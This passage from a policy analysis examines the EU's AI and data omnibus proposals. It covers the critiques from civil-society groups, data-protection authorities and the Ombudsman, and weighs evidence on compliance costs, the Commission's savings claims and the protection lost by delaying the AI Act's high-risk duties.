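European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, made the opposing case in *Deregulating digital rights* (2025), two months before the omnibus proposals. Its central claim is that "friction" is often the purpose of a rule. For example, the law requires a person to review an AI system's decisions because the system may be wrong, even though each review costs money. If officials judge such a rule mainly by how easily companies can follow it, they will always find a reason to cut it.

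The EDRi network added in *The digital rulebook is fit for purpose* (2026) that the benefits of protection are harder to measure than short-term savings. This is a serious objection to how the Compass set its goals, because the Commission gave percentages for the burden it would remove but none for the protection it would preserve. The Compass's defenders can answer that the targets cover only paperwork, which EDRi missed when it wrote in 2025 that commissioners would have to cut the laws in their fields by up to 35%.

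EDRi also objected that the AI Act was too new to judge. Draghi also thought it unclear how the high-risk rules would work in practice, but concluded from this that the EU should delay them. The choice depends largely on which mistake would be harder to repair. If the rules turn out badly, companies will have wasted money on compliance, and some may have dropped useful products. A mistaken delay will have left people without jobs or loans because of faulty systems, often without their knowing it.

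The Civil Liberties Union for Europe argued in *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* that a delay would itself create legal uncertainty and penalise providers who had taken the law seriously. A company that hired compliance staff for August 2026 has paid for them early, while a competitor that waited has saved the money. The objection uses one of the Commission's own arguments against it, since von der Leyen (2025) had counted a "stable and predictable legal environment" among Europe's strengths when she presented the Compass. Businesses can reply that preparing early, without standards, was also risky.

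In *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026), Amnesty International finds the delay especially worrying because the Act's grace period would also cover systems launched during the extra months. The need to wait for standards explains why the duties start later, but not why those systems should escape them once the standards exist. Parliament and the Council could have moved the start date and kept the old cut-off for existing systems.

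Many critics also blamed lobbying. In *EU*, the freedom-of-expression group ARTICLE 19, joining EDRi and 125 other organisations, including trade unions, called the coming proposals a covert attempt to dismantle protections under the name of "technical streamlining". On the day the Commission presented them, campaigners drove billboards through Brussels urging von der Leyen to stand up to Trump and Big Tech, according to The Brussels Times' *EU wants fewer cookies* (2025). That slogan fits the data omnibus, which would make it easier for companies such as Google and Meta to train AI on Europeans' personal data. It fits the AI omnibus less well, since the best-known demand to "stop the clock" came from European companies.

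### The data-protection authorities

The EU's data-protection authorities took a position between the Commission and its critics. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the two bodies supported making the AI Act easier to apply, provided this did not lower the protection of fundamental rights (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

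The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected to several specific changes, as Pingen (2026) summarises in *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*. They wanted to limit companies' use of sensitive data for detecting bias to cases where it is strictly necessary. They opposed ending the registration of systems that providers consider exempt, because providers might then claim the exemption too easily. They also wanted to keep companies' duty to ensure AI literacy among their staff.

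They were more hesitant about the delay. According to a summary from the Romanian authority, ANSPDCP, they thought some of the reasons for it might be "at least partially objective". But they still worried about people's rights while AI was changing so fast, and they asked the legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency.

The final law is close to the advice of the EDPB and EDPS on sensitive data and registration and partly follows it on literacy, but it does not reflect their doubts about the timetable for high-risk systems. Their opinion on the data omnibus, issued a month after that advice, was harsher. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* reports strong objections to some of the changes to the GDPR, which in their view would weaken protection and make the law harder to apply rather than simpler.

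### The Ombudsman on urgent law-making

Critics objected to the Commission's methods as well as its aims. Before the Commission published its proposals, *AIAL's Comments to the European Commission's Digital Omnibus* (2025), by researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, argued that the Commission wanted to remove red tape without assessing the effects on fundamental rights. The Commission's own "Better Regulation" rules normally call for an impact assessment and a public consultation before a significant proposal, but allow exceptions in urgent cases.

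The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined how the Commission had used that exception in three cases. They concerned the first omnibus, on companies' sustainability duties, and proposals on farm policy and migrant smuggling, but not the AI omnibus. In November 2025 she found shortcomings that together amounted to maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals*, the Commission gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability omnibus. The Commission published its evidence for the farm proposal only after the legislators had approved the law.

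More fundamentally, she objected that the rules do not define urgency. The Commission had relied on reasons as different as farmers' protests and its leaders' changing priorities, so almost anything could count as urgent if those leaders decided it was. The Commission replied in February 2026 that it had objective reasons to hurry in all three cases and needed room for judgement. It promised to record and explain future exceptions, and to publish its supporting analysis within three months of a proposal. In April it listed factors that can make a proposal urgent, including legal deadlines and "political context".

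European Ombudsman Anjinho was not fully satisfied when she closed the cases on 23 June 2026. In her *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), she called "political context" too vague and warned that urgent law-making could become normal in the EU. She also doubted that a call for evidence is enough consultation, because people have to respond before they know much about the options.

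Some of this applies to the AI omnibus, which the Commission prepared with a call for evidence but no impact assessment. The August 2026 deadline gave the Commission a better excuse for skipping the assessment than it had in the Ombudsman's cases. But the standards had been late since spring 2025, and an earlier start would have left time for at least a short assessment. The Commission also proposed the changes before completing the digital fitness check.

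### Scholars and lawyers who find the change too small

Some legal scholars think the AI Act itself is the problem. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the AI omnibus missed the chance to fix this. She finds the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that the EU has only given itself more time. Her point is hard to dismiss for stand-alone systems, whose providers will face nearly the same duties in December 2027 as they would have faced in August 2026. If those duties are excessive, the delay does not fix them.

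Some of the other changes are more than "cosmetic". Makers of machinery no longer fall directly under the Act, and small mid-caps face much lower maximum fines. The delay also matters for people whom the Act was supposed to start protecting in the summer of 2026.

The international law firm Linklaters had reached a similar verdict in *The EU Digital Omnibuses*, which calls the changes modest and doubts that they leave the EU with a simple framework. The journalist Mark Scott (2025) disagreed about their size, writing in *What the European Commission and Civil Society Both Get Wrong* that the Commission wanted to "significantly alter" both privacy standards and the AI rules. Both were writing about the two omnibuses together, and the data omnibus makes Scott's description easier to defend because it would change what counts as personal data.

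Raposo's side can use the fitness check to argue again for cutting the high-risk duties themselves. In its response to the review, EDRi asked the Commission instead to leave the protections as they are, help companies comply, and focus on enforcement.

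## What the evidence says on the disputed points

Much of this disagreement is about values, but some of it is about facts, and the evidence on those is patchy.

### Whether rules explain Europe's lag

In the Compass, the Commission supports its case for simplification by claiming that regulation is an obstacle to investment for two in three companies. *EIB Investment Survey 2023* (Delanote and Zeppi, 2023) reports the survey behind that claim. Interviewers for the European Investment Bank (EIB) asked roughly 13,000 firms, including some in the United States, whether each of nine factors was a major obstacle to their investment, a minor one or none. Business regulation was a major or minor obstacle for 61% of EU firms, which is closer to three in five than two in three. It ranked fourth, after energy costs (83%), a lack of skilled staff (81%) and uncertainty about the future (78%).

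The survey covered business regulation of every kind, national as well as European, rather than AI rules specifically. The interviews took place between April and July 2023, a year before the AI Act became law. In the US, 71% of firms complained about regulation, a larger share than in Europe. Within the EU, the share ranged from 29% in Denmark to 83% in Portugal. EU law is largely the same in both countries, so national rules and the way authorities apply them probably matter a great deal. However, a survey of existing firms misses companies that were never founded because of regulation.

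Europe lags much further behind the United States in building AI than in using it. The EU raises 5% of the world's venture capital and the United States 52%, according to the Draghi report. In the EIB survey, 29% of EU firms used big data or AI, compared with 35% of American firms. The venture capital gap is older than the AI Act, so the Act cannot have created it. Investors may have started to take the Act into account when the Commission proposed it in 2021, but that effect would be hard to separate from Europe's long-standing shortage of risk capital.

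Companies' use of AI has grown quickly while the Act has been coming into force. The share of EU firms using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20% in 2025, according to the European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026). The Compass had put it at 13%. Germany reached 37% in 2026, and Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* shows that 33% of German firms with 10 to 49 staff use AI, compared with 73% of those with 250 or more. This growth does not prove the Act harmless, since its high-risk duties have not started and firms might have adopted AI faster without it.

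Eurostat's survey of why firms do not use AI is the best evidence on the business side. Among firms that had considered AI but were not using it in 2025, 70% lacked the expertise, 54% were unclear about the legal consequences and 53% worried about data protection, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the Bulgarian chamber of commerce (BCCI). Euronews (2026) gives such answers as a share of all firms, which lowers legal uncertainty to 7.5% and data protection to 8%, because most firms without AI have never considered it. Being unsure what the law requires is also different from finding it too strict, and guidance and finished standards could resolve the uncertainty without removing any duty.

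Estimates of the AI Act's own costs date from 2021 and concern the Commission's first draft. The Commission expected a provider to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on bringing an average high-risk system, worth €170,000, into line with the requirements, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having it checked. Together, these costs equal 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft, calculated that the Act could cost a small firm with one high-risk system up to €400,000 and the European economy €31 billion over five years.

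Much of the difference for a single firm comes from the quality management system, the internal procedures the Act requires of providers. A firm without one must build it, however many AI systems it sells, while a maker of medical devices already has most of it. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the study behind the Commission's figures, replied that the €31 billion estimate was far too high, partly because many firms already meet some of the requirements. All these figures are forecasts, and no provider has yet had to comply with the final high-risk rules.

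Many of Draghi's other remedies remain unfinished, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of regulation. Nestoras (2026), in *Competitiveness the European Way*, reviews 27 of Draghi's measures on AI and advanced technologies, using data from the Brussels think tank EPIC. By December 2025 the EU had carried out two of them, both on semiconductors. It had partly carried out four, was working on 18 and had done nothing on three. Nestoras argues that fixed compliance costs burden small firms most. That is plausible, but he supports it with qualitative ratings and gives no cost figures. He also concludes that a lack of skills limits the use of AI more than a lack of infrastructure does.

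Regulation probably explains a modest part of Europe's lag, and the AI Act very little of it so far. The best evidence that digital rules can do economic damage is still the research on the GDPR that Draghi cited. From about 2028, researchers will be able to test the AI Act's effects properly by comparing firms whose products fall just inside the high-risk list with those whose products fall just outside it.

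### How much of the Draghi report the EU has carried out

Estimates of how much of the Draghi report as a whole the EU has implemented range from 11% to 31%, mostly because the organisations tracking it count differently. EPIC tracks 383 recommendations and weights them equally. According to Nestoras, the EU had fully implemented 11% of them in September 2025, meaning that binding rules were in place and working. Including partly implemented ones brings the figure to 31%.

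Institut Montaigne, a think tank in Paris, divides the same report into 567 recommendations and arrives at 30% for measures adopted up to 1 May 2026. The similarity to 31% is a coincidence, because the methods differ. Institut Montaigne gives partial credit, weights complex reforms more heavily, and counts national measures and texts that are not laws. A recommendation that the EU has half adopted adds nothing to EPIC's strict score, a full point to its looser score, and a fraction of a point to Institut Montaigne's.

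A third tracker, from the Joint European Disruptive Initiative (JEDI), stood at 26% in September 2026, and at 25% for defence, space and AI together. According to Vasques, in *EU falls short on Draghi reform agenda, new report shows*, JEDI counts only execution and found that the EU had fully executed none of thirty key policies. The three results do not establish a trend. They also measure policy rather than its effects, so a high score would not mean that European AI companies were doing better. Institut Montaigne itself considers the EU broadly on schedule but European competitiveness still in decline.

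### Whether the delay lowers costs or only moves them

Delaying the AI Act's obligations by sixteen months removes some compliance costs and postpones others. Suppose a provider would spend €100,000 once to bring its system into line with the Act, and €30,000 a year to keep it there. The delay saves the provider €40,000 in yearly costs. It still has to spend the €100,000, and doing so later is worth only about €6,000 if its money earns 5% a year. The saving is much larger for a firm that withdraws its product before December 2027, or that launches it before then and relies on the Act's grace period, because that firm may never have to pay either cost.

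Firms also save money if they can build to a finished standard instead of guessing and rebuilding. That depends on how soon CEN and CENELEC finish the standards. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, including skipping the final vote on some drafts, and aimed to have the main standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment, also in October 2025. This was a useful place to start because quality management is probably the largest fixed cost for a new provider.

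A finished standard gives a provider the presumption of conformity only after the Commission has assessed it and published its reference in the Official Journal. Even if the standards bodies met their target and the Commission acted at once, providers of stand-alone systems would have about eleven months to apply the standards before the duties begin, which is tight for a company that has to change how it collects data or tests a product.

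Firms that prepared for August 2026 will still benefit from some of what they spent. The duties have hardly changed, so their risk assessments and documentation will still be useful in 2027, and some customers will value them sooner. But the firms may have to redo some of the work once the standards exist, and any compliance staff they keep until then are an extra yearly cost.

Surveys of providers' spending before and after December 2027 would show how much the delay saved them. The EU's public database of high-risk systems will help less because providers relying on the grace period don't have to register. Systems that escape the rules altogether will be the hardest to count.

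### Whether the savings are real

The Commission's savings target of €37.5 billion a year is a quarter of the €150 billion in recurring administrative costs that Eurostat estimated for 2022. In its work programme for 2027, the Commission wrote that its proposals so far "could save" €22.3 billion a year "once fully implemented". That is 59% of the target, assuming legislators adopt every proposal and firms get the full benefit.

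The European Commission is less careful on its web page about simplification, where it writes that its initiatives "have resulted in" more than €22 billion of annual savings, although the same page lists many of the proposals as still under negotiation. The twelve omnibuses account for about €14 billion of the total, and other initiatives for the rest. Adding up the Commission's estimates by legal status gives a less favorable picture.

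| Status in late November 2026 | Omnibus packages | Estimated saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted in full | Sustainability reporting and carbon border levy; farm policy; defence; InvestEU | €8.2 billion |
| Adopted in part | Digital (AI and data); food and feed safety; small mid-caps; chemicals | €2.8 billion |
| Not adopted | Taxation; environment; energy labelling; cars | €3.0 billion |

The packages adopted in full are worth €8.2 billion, or 22% of the €37.5 billion target. About 70% of that comes from sustainability reporting and the carbon border levy. The €8.2 billion figure is too high, because the estimates are for the Commission's proposals, which Parliament and the Council often changed. Some of the new laws are also directives, which save firms nothing until governments write them into national law.

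The AI omnibus would save €297 million to €433 million, a small share (6% to 9%) of the €5 billion that the whole digital package could save by 2029, according to the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025). The Commission expects the package to save €1.2 billion a year. A single staff working document, SWD(2025) 836, accompanies both the AI omnibus and the data omnibus.

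Both numbers are now out of date. Saving €5 billion at €1.2 billion a year takes about four years, but only three remain, with the data omnibus still not adopted at the end of 2026. The range for the AI omnibus dates from before legislators changed the proposal, including by keeping the registration duty that the Commission wanted to drop.

In the same announcement, the Commission wrote that European Business Wallets, a proposed digital tool for companies to identify themselves and exchange official documents, might save another €150 billion a year. That equals Eurostat's estimate of all recurring administrative costs in the EU. The two figures must measure different things, which is a good reason to check what each of the Commission's savings estimates covers before adding them up.

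Officials usually estimate a law's administrative costs in advance, by multiplying the number of firms by the hours a task takes and the hourly cost of labour. Eurostat could check these estimates by repeating its 2022 estimate, with the same method, once the new laws have applied for a year or two. Otherwise the Commission's estimates could show that it had met its target even if firms noticed little difference.

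### What protection people lose in the meantime

People affected by stand-alone systems will get the protection of the high-risk duties sixteen months later than the EU had promised. Nobody loses a protection they already had, because these duties had never applied. Until they do, providers of recruitment or credit-scoring software have none of them, such as checking training data or keeping logs. Employers do not have to tell applicants about the software, and banks do not have to assess its effects on fundamental rights. The twelve-month delay for products matters less, since a surgical robot, for example, must still pass the EU's existing safety checks for medical devices.

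Software of this kind is already common at work. In a Eurobarometer survey, 42% of small and mid-sized firms used AI or "algorithmic management", meaning digital systems that help managers assign tasks or judge performance (The Brussels Times, *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*, 2026). This share is much higher than Eurostat's because the category is broader. Of the firms using these tools, 36% used them to monitor performance and productivity, or about 15% of all firms surveyed. Some of those monitoring tools would not count as high-risk, or even as AI.

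Several other laws still apply. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. This rule may cover few decisions at work, because only 2% of the firms in the Eurobarometer survey fully automated their decisions. Equality law forbids discrimination whether or not software is involved, but a rejected applicant must first present facts that suggest discrimination. Such facts could be found in the documentation and logs that the AI Act will require.

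Borrowers are better protected than job applicants. Under EU consumer credit rules that apply from 20 November 2026, people can ask for an explanation and a human review of the decision when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. Delivery riders and drivers who work through apps are also gaining protection, under a directive that member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. The revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation when a defective system injures them or damages their property, but not when they miss out on a job.

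The new bans on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material are a real gain for victims, though they do nothing for someone whom a faulty AI system turns down for a job. EU law already required member states, by June 2027, to make it a crime to share intimate deepfakes without consent, but that law punishes the person who spreads the image. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also allowed fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for companies that offer the tools to make such images.

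The harm that the delay causes will be hard to measure because the postponed duties include those that would have produced the necessary records. Researchers and equality bodies could fill part of the gap by testing recruitment software with pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or sex, as they have long done with human employers.
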